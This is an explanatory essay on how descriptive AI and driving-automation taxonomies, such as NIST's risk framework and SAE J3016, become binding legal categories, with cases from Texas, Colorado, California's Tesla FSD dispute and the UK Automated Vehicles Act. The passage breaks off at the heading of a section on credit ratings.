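# How AI Capability Taxonomies Become Legal Categories

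## How a descriptive scheme acquires legal force

AI capability taxonomies sort AI systems into classes by what the systems can do or how much harm they could cause. Engineering societies, AI companies and researchers write most of them, usually to give people in a field a common vocabulary. Some later appear in statutes, regulations and contracts. A system's class may then determine whether its maker needs a permit, must report an accident or has to pay a fine.

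Labels had legal consequences long before AI. In 1883 the United States Congress put a 10 per cent duty on imported vegetables and let most fruit in free. The tomato is botanically a fruit, so the Nix family, New York importers, sued the customs collector to recover the duty. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) the Supreme Court agreed with them about the botany but ruled against them, because it read the tariff in ordinary language, and people who buy and cook tomatoes treat them as vegetables. Botanists and grocers had used the word "vegetable" differently for years without trouble, but a court had to choose one meaning once the duty depended on it.

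### Describing and regulating

A descriptive taxonomy sorts systems into named classes without setting rules for them, so its boundaries can be loose. If two engineers disagree about where a borderline system belongs, each can explain what they mean and carry on working. But if the classification determines whether a company owes $200,000, the company and the official who enforces the rule need to settle which class the system belongs to.

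Lawmakers have often borrowed descriptions too loose to serve as legal categories. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects one hundred definitions of AI from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements across sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording broad enough to cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and another third had no definition. The sample mixes binding and non-binding texts, so the count alone does not show how serious the problem is. Wording this broad could do considerable harm in a licensing rule but does little in a national strategy.

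Drafters can take a definition that suits one purpose and reuse it for another. In 2018 Congress defined AI for the Department of Defense in five alternative parts, one of which covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". Mark Dalton discusses this definition in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative drafters that Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) edited for the research group Aspen Digital. The department needed a common term so that its branches could plan, budget and buy together, and a broad definition suited that purpose. Later drafters have adopted this definition unchanged, by cross-reference, more often than any other. In a law with penalties, the same breadth would leave many companies unsure whether they had any duties.

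Lawyers distinguish hard law, meaning statutes and government regulations, from soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) uses "soft law" for the standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles that industry groups, non-profits and standards bodies tend to write. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) warns against treating the two kinds as interchangeable just because their contents overlap. The European Union's AI Act binds companies. Accredited auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but a certified company could still be in breach of the Act. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, is voluntary guidance with no certificate.

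A document's legal status can change while its text stays the same. NIST still offers its framework for voluntary use, but Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement offices increasingly expect companies to follow it, and that state legislators have written it into law.

A label can also change while the legal class stays the same. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal communications and other non-statutory documents. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers exactly the same systems as the old one. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that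 AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the federal definition, a program that recommends films is super intelligence, but this creates no new duties because the order did not change the statutes.

### Four routes into law

An outside scheme can become binding in four ways, and they differ in who can alter the wording afterwards.

The most direct way for a law to give a descriptive scheme legal force is to cite the document that contains it instead of reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. California's rules for self-driving cars take their levels of driving automation from a publication of SAE International, an engineering society, "which is hereby incorporated by reference". Anyone who wants to know what the rules require therefore has to read the SAE publication too.

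Lawmakers may instead copy a definition or a number into the statute. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation that defined an AI system. Congress put nearly the same words into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, under which AI makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump's order uses the Act's definition. Lawmakers copy numbers in the same way. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable models, defines a frontier model partly by a training compute threshold of "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

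A definition copied into law does not change when its author revises the original. The OECD has since widened its definition to cover systems that generate content, but the copy in the United States Code still lacks the word "content". Copying can also remove context. Cavello and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters and found that people reused whole definitions, or combined them, with little knowledge of the assumptions behind the originals. The copy may also leave out a neighbouring term that narrowed the original definition, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision".

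A legislature can also require a company to follow a document that the company wrote. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

The last route is the safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability, or presumes that it complies, if it follows a named standard or code. Texas gives a defence to certain companies that substantially comply with "the most recent version" of a NIST document. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Companies don't have to follow these documents, but one that doesn't must defend itself or show compliance some other way, so a cautious legal department has reason to treat them as binding.

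### When the outside document changes

Technical documents are revised, so a law that refers to one needs a way to handle new editions. A static reference cites one dated version, and later revisions have no legal effect until the lawmaker adopts them. A dynamic reference cites the document as revised over time, so its author can change what the law requires by revising it.

Federal agencies in the United States may use only static references in their regulations. Ordinarily an agency has to publish a rule in full in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, before it can hold people to it. The Freedom of Information Act allows an exception for outside material that is reasonably available to the people it affects, if the Director of the Federal Register approves. Under Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must identify the exact edition, file a copy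 with the Office of the Federal Register, summarise the material in the preamble to the rule and explain how interested people can get it. Approval covers only that edition, so to move to a new one the agency has to amend its own regulation, which usually means a proposal, public comment and a final rule. Part 51 doesn't bind Congress or the states, and some state legislatures write dynamic references.

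The main objection to incorporating an outside standard into law is that it lets unelected people make law. If a statute requires wiring to follow the current electrical code, the committee that revises the code can create an offence without a vote in any legislature. American courts have worried about this for a century. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, and told the legislature to copy out any rule it wanted and pass it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the majority's business interests might conflict with those of the producers they bound. Technical committees raise the same concern,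 because many of their members work for companies that will have to meet the standard.

The doctrine allows private parties to help. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures used to set carriers' charges, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. A static reference easily passes that kind of test because a public body adopts what the committee proposes. A dynamic reference to a private standard is harder to defend, though courts may be more lenient where the document supplies only an optional defence and creates no offence.

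Defenders of dynamic reference reply that legislatures cannot keep up. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session only in odd-numbered years, so lawmakers who tied a law to one edition in 2025 would ordinarily have no chance to update it before 2027. In about the same amount of time, AI developers went from building chatbots to building systems that carry out software projects for a day or more. A law tied to an obsolete edition may require precautions that engineers have abandoned as useless, or omit ones they now consider basic.

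Cavello and colleagues also argue from administrative law. Congress used to leave unclear terms for agencies to update, and courts would defer to any reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and the handbook's introduction concludes that legislators can no longer leave this work to agencies. This overstates the ruling. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and courts must respect such a grant. But if Congress leaves a term vague, it can no longer rely on courts to defer to the agency's reading.

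Speed is a good reason to update a standard often, but a weaker reason to give its author final authority over the updates. European product law offers a compromise. Standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a manufacturer who follows one is legally presumed to meet EU requirements. The presumption starts only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a public authority reviews each edition, which adds some delay.

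### Who may read the standard

Standards bodies usually hold copyright in their documents, and many depend partly on income from selling them. When a government incorporates one into law, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit founded by the campaigner Carl Malamud, has fought this in the United States and Europe by posting standards online or demanding their release.

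In the United States, three standards organisations, including the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), sued Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Public.Resource.Org, holding that non-commercial posting of standards that agencies have incorporated into law is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court gave weight to the purpose of the posting, which was to tell the public what the law is, and to the thin evidence that years of free posting had hurt the plaintiffs' sales. Static reference is one reason to doubt the harm. The plaintiffs had updated all 185 standards at issue in the appeal, but regulators had been much slower to update their citations, so builders and engineers who wanted the current edition would probably still buy it. The court did not decide whether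 a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. It also left the standards bodies free to charge for editions that no agency has adopted.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result on different grounds in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024). The two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards body. The Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people need to be able to read the law to know their own rights and check whether others are obeying it. The standards were formally voluntary, so the ruling extends to safe harbours. A document can count as law that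 the public has a right to see even if following it only gives a company a presumption of compliance.

Neither court addressed who may rewrite a standard. Control over the next edition of NIST's framework may be a difficulty, but access never has been, since NIST publishes the framework free of charge.

### NIST's framework as a defence under state law

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations that build or use AI. It groups their work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST describes it as a "living document" that it will review regularly. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, a companion for systems that produce content such as text and images. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the Profile.

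Texas wrote the Profile into a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or intentionally engaging in unlawful discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

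The defence is narrower than summaries tend to suggest, because following NIST's advice does not by itself excuse a violation. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review process. NIST's advice matters only for internal review, which counts if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework.

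The words "most recent version" make this a dynamic reference. Suppose a company in Austin has built its internal review around the July 2024 Profile, and NIST then issues a new version with thirty more actions. From that day the company's defence depends on the new list, even though no Texas legislator has voted on it and no Texas agency has approved it. If NIST shortened the list instead, the defence would become easier in the same way.

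The company could switch to ISO/IEC 42001 or argue that the older edition remains a recognised framework in its own right. Many companies will never need the defence, because the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix. The defence matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry the largest fines.

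Colorado went further than Texas but replaced its law before it took effect, which leaves Texas as the working example of the two. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove, to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with "the latest version" of NIST's main framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the new law drops the category of "high-risk" AI systems and regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It will apply from 1 January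 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

NIST is revising its main AI framework. In June 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and in August the agency still described the revision as in progress. Part of the reason is political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

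The notice concerns the main framework, and Texas law names the Profile, so completing the revision would not automatically change the Texas defence. But the Profile organises its suggested actions under the main framework's four functions, and its twelve risk areas include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, which are close to the three subjects the White House wants removed. If NIST makes the same deletions in the Profile, a company could keep its Texas defence while doing less about those subjects. NIST is a public agency, so the usual objection to delegating to private bodies doesn't quite apply, but it answers to the president, and Texas voters have no more say over its drafting than they would over a trade association's.

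The renaming of AI adds a complication because the Texas statute quotes the Profile's full title, including "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that had its new name by 30 September 2026, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, and Trump's order does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. But on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems that uses "SI systems" throughout and belongs to a new numbered series; the previous edition had "AI" in its number. If NIST renamed a new Generative AI Profile in the same way, its title would no longer match the one in the statute. A Texas court would probably still accept it as the most recent version, but a defendant might have to litigate the point first.

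### Three questions for any scheme that becomes law

The Texas defence is a small provision, but it raises questions that matter for much larger ones, including how they affect incentives. When a class or a document determines who pays, companies have a reason to make their systems safer, but also a reason to work on the paperwork or the label instead. Texas rewards a company for finding its own violations, which seems healthy, but a company can meet a good part of a framework like NIST's by writing policies.

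The definition also leaves out some of the systems the Texas statute regulates. The statute applies to AI systems in general, but the Profile it names deals with generative ones. A lender whose scoring model outputs only a number will find little in the Profile to comply with and must look for another recognised framework.

Another consideration is who can change the scheme after it becomes binding, on whose instructions, and whether people subject to the law have any say before the change takes effect. In Texas, a federal agency controls revisions, and the White House is directing part of the current one. The state legislature can respond at its next session.

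## The SAE driving automation levels in California's vehicle rules

California used a descriptive scheme, SAE J3016, to decide who needs a permit well before Texas wrote NIST's Profile into a legal defence. In J3016, SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, which Google DeepMind researchers later used as a model for levels of artificial general intelligence. Under the state's vehicle rules, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it tests a car with a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature on public roads or provides one to customers. A car with a Level 2 feature needs no such permit, even if it can steer itself across a city.

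### How J3016 assigns a level

SAE bases its levels on the work a driver does, which it calls the dynamic driving task. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, deciding how to respond, carrying out the response, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. It doesn't include choosing a destination or planning the trip. The levels apply only to systems that do part or all of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment.

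When a system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle, a person or an automated system must take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the shoulder. SAE calls this response the fallback and those conditions the operational design domain. One feature's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, and another's the streets of central Phoenix at any hour.

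A feature's level depends on how its designers divide the work between the driver and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
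| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A driver using a Level 2 feature must watch the road the whole time and correct the system's mistakes, often without a warning. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request.

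Levels apply to features, not to cars. One car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and the level in use at any moment depends on which of them the driver has switched on. A feature's level depends on the roles its design gives the driver and the system, whatever they actually do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. This person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

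Section 8.2 of the 2021 edition ties a feature's level to its "production design intent", meaning what the manufacturer is designing the finished product to do. Suppose a company is developing a taxi that will drive with nobody at the wheel, but is testing prototypes with an engineer on board ready to take over. The prototypes are already Level 4, and under the same section it is incorrect to call them Level 2 just because the engineer supervises them.

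An SAE level describes what the manufacturer intends a system to do. This suits engineers, who need a name for what they are building before it works. But it makes the levels a poor measure of safety, since a Level 4 prototype that runs red lights is still Level 4. It also means nobody can determine a level just by watching a car drive, because a Level 2 car and a Level 4 prototype could make the same trip with the same alert person in the driver's seat. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence about which level it intended.

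SAE publishes J3016 as a recommended practice, and its scope statement offers the levels as a way "to describe the full range of driving automation features". A summary of the original edition called the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". SAE issued that edition in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and grew to cover human roles, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres. A revision that gives engineers a better account of their field might also change who needs a permit where a regulator has adopted the levels.

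### From a vocabulary to a permit requirement

The federal government was the first to give the levels some official standing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had published its own levels in 2013, and for a while the industry had two scales. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation chose SAE's. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the new policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems, in both test and production vehicles. NHTSA would review the designation and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.

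The regulated company made the initial decision about which level its system belonged to. Choosing the wrong level had little consequence beyond a possible letter from NHTSA, because the policy was guidance and the government only asked companies to report voluntarily on how they had followed it.

In 2012, California's legislature told the DMV to regulate autonomous vehicles, which it defined by their capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving cars without a testing permit. It argued that it did not need one because a person was monitoring every car, so none of them was autonomous under the law. The DMV revoked the registrations of sixteen cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona.

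Uber's reading would have made much of the law meaningless. The legislature had provided for testing with a human driver on board, but if the driver's presence exempted a car from the law, no car would ever have needed a permit for that kind of testing.

The DMV's 2018 deployment rules brought in the SAE levels. Before its latest revision, *Section 228.02* of the California Code of Regulations (2018) defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could perform the dynamic driving task without a person's control or monitoring and that met SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The definition expressly excluded cars with driver-assistance systems that could not drive unmonitored. SAE had drawn the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to help engineers communicate, and California's rules now also used it to determine which vehicles needed a permit.

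The definition combined two tests. Capability is what a car can do, whereas an SAE level describes what its maker is designing it to do. The two tests usually lead to the same result for a finished product, but they can lead to different results for unfinished software that its maker releases to the public and improves every few weeks.

### Tesla's Level 2 label

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software meant to handle city streets as well as motorways. Tesla held a California permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver but did not treat the beta as such testing. In a letter to the DMV dated 20 November, it wrote that the software "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". In another, dated 14 December, it also described the eventual public release as Level 2.

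William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputed the label. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), they argued that the beta qualified as Level 3 or 4. They published a shorter version of the argument in JURIST, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

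Widen and Koopman's main evidence was Tesla's sales material. Tesla told buyers that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" in almost all circumstances. Widen and Koopman matched this description to SAE's definition of Level 4 phrase by phrase. Driving whole trips is sustained performance, and "almost all circumstances" is an operational design domain. If the person in the driver's seat takes no action, the system must be doing the entire driving task and the fallback as well. The word "designed" shows intent. If Tesla expected its eventual customers to handle the fallback, the feature would still be Level 3, which California also regulates.

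Widen and Koopman argued that the November letter covered what the software could do at the time, whereas the level depends on what Tesla was designing it to do. They argued that the December letter concerned a "final release", and that Tesla could keep the software in beta indefinitely. They also found no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2. This last point is the least convincing part of their case, because saying that software keeps a car firmly rooted in Level 2 most naturally means that the software is Level 2.

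Tesla could better reply that the promises described a future product, and that the software it had released was a driver-assistance feature with a more modest design. The same sales material said that unsupervised use would depend on regulatory approval and on reliability far beyond that of human drivers. J3016 assigns levels to features, but it gives little guidance on whether the current release and the product it may become in five years are one feature or two.

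Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had criticised Uber's unpermitted testing in 2016, reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) separates a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. On this view, Tesla was partly right, because FSD needed an attentive driver and was therefore functionally a Level 2 system. But it was aspirationally an automated driving system, since its name described the goal and the word "beta" indicated that it was still in development. Tesla's chief executive had explained that the company could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally, "hence public beta".

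Smith also answered the argument about capability. A system under development may be able to drive without human monitoring, though not safely, much as some children can drive a car. The test driver is there to provide the safety the system lacks. Unlike Uber's reading, this one gives the statute's testing provisions something to apply to.

The distinction between functional and aspirational levels could cover too many cars if ambition alone were enough, because most carmakers hope to sell more automation later. Smith also considered how the cars were described and used. In 2016 he had distinguished Tesla's Autopilot from Uber's cars partly because Tesla did not call its cars self-driving, and partly because they were on the road mainly to take their occupants somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was using the name "self-driving", choosing which customers received the beta and instructing them to supervise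 it closely, which resembled the legislature's description of a test driver.

Smith, Widen and Koopman all thought Tesla was breaking the rules, but they disagreed about which ones. Smith regarded the customers as Tesla's designated testers and concluded that the testing rules applied. In their JURIST essay, Widen and Koopman pointed out that under the regulations a manufacturer's designee drives the manufacturer's cars, and these customers were driving their own. They concluded that Tesla had, in the legal sense, deployed an autonomous vehicle to the public rather than tested one, and had done so without a deployment permit. Tesla appeared never to have applied for one.

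In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering its position on Tesla's software, citing, among other reasons, videos of dangerous driving. It did not reclassify the software. That July it instead took Tesla to an administrative court over the product names and accused the company of false advertising, arguing that cars with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

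In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the names had misled buyers. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to stop using the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, and lifted the threat of suspension.

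Widen and Koopman had foreseen this difficulty for Tesla. They wrote that if the company denied that it intended to build a Level 3 or 4 system, its marketing was misleading. The state brought a case over the marketing, and Tesla resolved it by changing the marketing language. It did not have to get a permit, collect test data for the DMV or alter how the software drove.

### The value of staying at Level 2

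A company that remains at Level 2 avoids the process set out in the 2026 version of the rules, which moves from testing with a driver to testing without one and then to commercial deployment. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a light vehicle must cover at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial deployment, and a heavy one at least 1,000,000, of which 200,000 must be in California. Companies must also obtain a permit modification before they change a vehicle's level of automation.

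California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explained the draft rules, lists small fees: $3,600 for a driverless testing permit and $70 to modify one. Reporting costs far more. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the department that the draft would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department then relaxed several reporting duties, so the final cost is probably lower. A company whose product stays at Level 2 avoids all of these costs.

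In 2023 the DMV gave Mercedes-Benz a deployment permit for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature that lets the driver look away from the road. The permit covered only certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla had no deployment permit, but its customers could use FSD on city streets, at higher speeds and at night. Both arrangements follow from the levels, since only Mercedes's customers could stop watching the road. But a carmaker comparing the two might well decide to keep the driver responsible and offer a feature that works in more places.

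Carmakers made a related complaint about the 2025 draft. Volkswagen told the DMV that duties designed for driverless fleets, such as responding to electronic orders to leave an emergency area, made little sense for a privately owned Level 3 car with a driver in it. Mercedes-Benz asked for rules that took account of Level 3's features. The DMV gave Level 3 cars their own category of incident reports and let makers of privately owned Level 3 cars omit the time and place of each incident. This slightly narrowed the regulatory gap between Levels 2 and 3.

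A company may have a legitimate reason to stay at Level 2. Its software might not be good enough to drive alone, so it keeps the driver responsible and uses cameras to check where the driver is looking. In that case, the rules would have encouraged a safer product. But a company can also keep the Level 2 label by writing a stern warning in the owner's manual, because the level depends on the role the design gives the driver, not on whether drivers perform it.

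The scheme also has no separate level for the most capable supervised systems, which the industry often markets as "Level 2+". A basic Level 2 car keeps its lane and its distance on a motorway while the driver holds the wheel. More advanced systems allow hands-free driving, or follow a route through junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights. SAE puts them all in Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road, but the risks differ. Drivers tend to stay alert when they must correct a system every minute. If it makes only one serious mistake a month, they may have stopped paying attention by the time it happens. A law that begins at Level 3 does not address this problem, which gets worse as Level 2 systems improve.

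Other laws cover part of the gap. Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or more automated systems, and the agency can seek a recall of any car with a safety defect. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars to update the FSD beta after NHTSA raised concerns about how it behaved at intersections. But federal regulators generally find such problems after the software is on the road, whereas a California permit requires evidence beforehand.

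One alternative would be to regulate all public testing, whatever the automation level. Finished cruise-control products would stay under ordinary vehicle law, but anyone using public roads to develop an automated driving system would have to follow SAE J3018, a separate guide to safe road testing. This would make classification easier, but regulators would still have to decide when a customer's car is part of a test. Smith pointed out that software updates and public betas have blurred the line between testing and deployment.

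### The old and new definitions

California adopted its new rules in April 2026, a year after proposing them. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* keeps the SAE levels as the boundary but changes how the department decides which side a vehicle is on.

The old definition cited J3016 "(APR2021), as may be revised, which is hereby incorporated by reference". It is doubtful that the words "as may be revised" made this a dynamic reference, which would automatically adopt later versions of J3016, because under California's general rules on incorporation an agency must identify the document by title and date unless a statute requires it to enforce later amendments as well.

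Smith noted in 2021 that the edition California then cited did not contain the sentence about test drivers, although later editions did. In April 2022 the DMV amended the deployment definition through a "change without regulatory effect", a procedure for corrections that don't alter anyone's duties. This amendment was probably the switch to the 2021 edition. If so, the procedure brought into the regulation the sentence that best supported the case against Tesla.

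The new definition cites the April 2021 edition and omits "as may be revised", so later editions don't apply automatically. It also drops the formal words of incorporation, though nobody can apply the definition without reading SAE's document. The DMV gave no specific reason for changing the definition, but it did explain why it took the same approach to NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Volkswagen had asked for wording that would adapt to future federal changes, and Waymo wanted a reference to whichever version was current. The DMV cited the June 2025 version and told Volkswagen that it would adopt later versions by amending its own rules. If NHTSA withdraws the order, California will continue to apply the 2025 reporting requirements.

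This control makes the rules slower to update. The department proposed the new rules in April 2025, held a hearing at which thirty people spoke, received eighty written comments and ran two further rounds of comment before adopting them a year later. If SAE divided Level 2 into several classes, California would need to go through a similar process before its permits could reflect the change.

A bigger change is that the definition now covers intent: a vehicle falls under the rules if it is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" in a way that meets Level 3, 4 or 5. Widen and Koopman had to find design intent in a section of SAE's document that lawyers might never read, but the DMV has now put it in the regulation. The new definition also omits the old exclusion for driver-assistance systems, although Level 2 features still fall outside it unless their makers intend them to reach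 a higher level.

Tesla, or any company in its position, could argue that the adopted definition requires actual capability, whatever the company's goals are. Under the definition's first sentence, an autonomous vehicle "is capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring, and only the second sentence adds the alternative of being designed with that goal. When the DMV explained its draft in 2025, it applied the alternative to the first requirement as well. The company could also argue that the department could not have dropped the capability requirement, because the legislature defined the technology by its capability. The DMV could answer with Smith's argument that unsafe capability is still capability. It could also point to its definition of an automated driving system, which covers technology "designed to make" a vehicle perform the whole driving task.

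A goal is also a less stable basis for regulation than a machine. Suppose a carmaker sells a hands-free motorway feature and announces that in two years a software update will let drivers read a book. The announcement doesn't change the cars already on the road, but it strengthens the case for calling them autonomous vehicles. The carmaker could reply that the reading version will be a separate feature. A rule meant to discourage misleading labels might also lead companies to say less about what they are building.

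The rules also classify a vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle even if a person on board monitors it and performs the fallback, contrary to Uber's argument in 2016. The old deployment definition had no such provision. In the 2025 draft, "autonomous test vehicle" covered only vehicles "operated solely by the manufacturer for testing purposes", which might have excluded beta software in a customer's own car. The final version omits "solely by the manufacturer", so it can cover testing in which customers drive.

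Finally, the department may use "any relevant information available to the department" to decide whether a vehicle has a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature. This includes demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators and media sources. A company's own label is now one piece of evidence among several. The videos of FSD drives that Widen and Koopman relied on would plainly count, as would a chief executive's interview about what the software is for.

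The DMV explained this only briefly. In 2025 it called J3016 the leading standards document for driving automation and said the new wording would let it rely on any relevant information. It added the examples in December 2025 to give companies "clarity" about what it might consider. It didn't discuss FSD or say how it would weigh a company's marketing against its engineering documents.

Manufacturers objected more strongly to other provisions. The department's summary of Tesla's comments on the first draft lists objections to fixed mileage thresholds, reports that duplicated federal ones, equipment mandates and the range of officers who could issue notices of noncompliance. It records no objection to the new classification test, although the draft already contained the words "any relevant information".

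The standard of evidence is nonetheless open to criticism. Companies complained that the DMV could demand information based on unverified reports, and argued that investigations should start from substantiated incidents. In response, the DMV dropped a list of grounds for such demands. It applied no similar limit to classification, where a news story may help decide whether a company needs a permit. But the manufacturer usually has the best evidence of its own intentions and an interest in keeping it private. If the DMV could consider only what a company chose to submit, the company would again come close to classifying itself. The clause also allows the DMV to look beyond the label without requiring it to do so.

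### Categories written for the law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own "self-driving test" instead of using SAE's levels as legal categories. The Act followed a long review by the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. A vehicle passes the test if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately.

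California's rule is written so that either intent or capability can be enough, while the British test requires both, plus a safety standard that J3016 leaves out. The difference makes sense because California uses its definition to decide who must apply for permission, and a broad definition includes unfinished systems. Britain uses its test to decide which vehicles the government may authorise as self-driving, so a narrow test excludes them.

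British authorisation also gives companies a reason to want the label. If an authorised car still needs someone in the driver's seat, that person becomes a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system takes on continuing duties to the regulator. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it can't. California had to use separate laws to deal with Tesla's product names and its permits.

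Most of the British scheme still needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027. Like SAE's levels, its categories don't account for how rarely a supervising driver has to intervene, so a car that drives itself across London while its owner watches the road is not self-driving under the Act, even if the owner almost never intervenes.

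## Credit ratings in United States financial regulation

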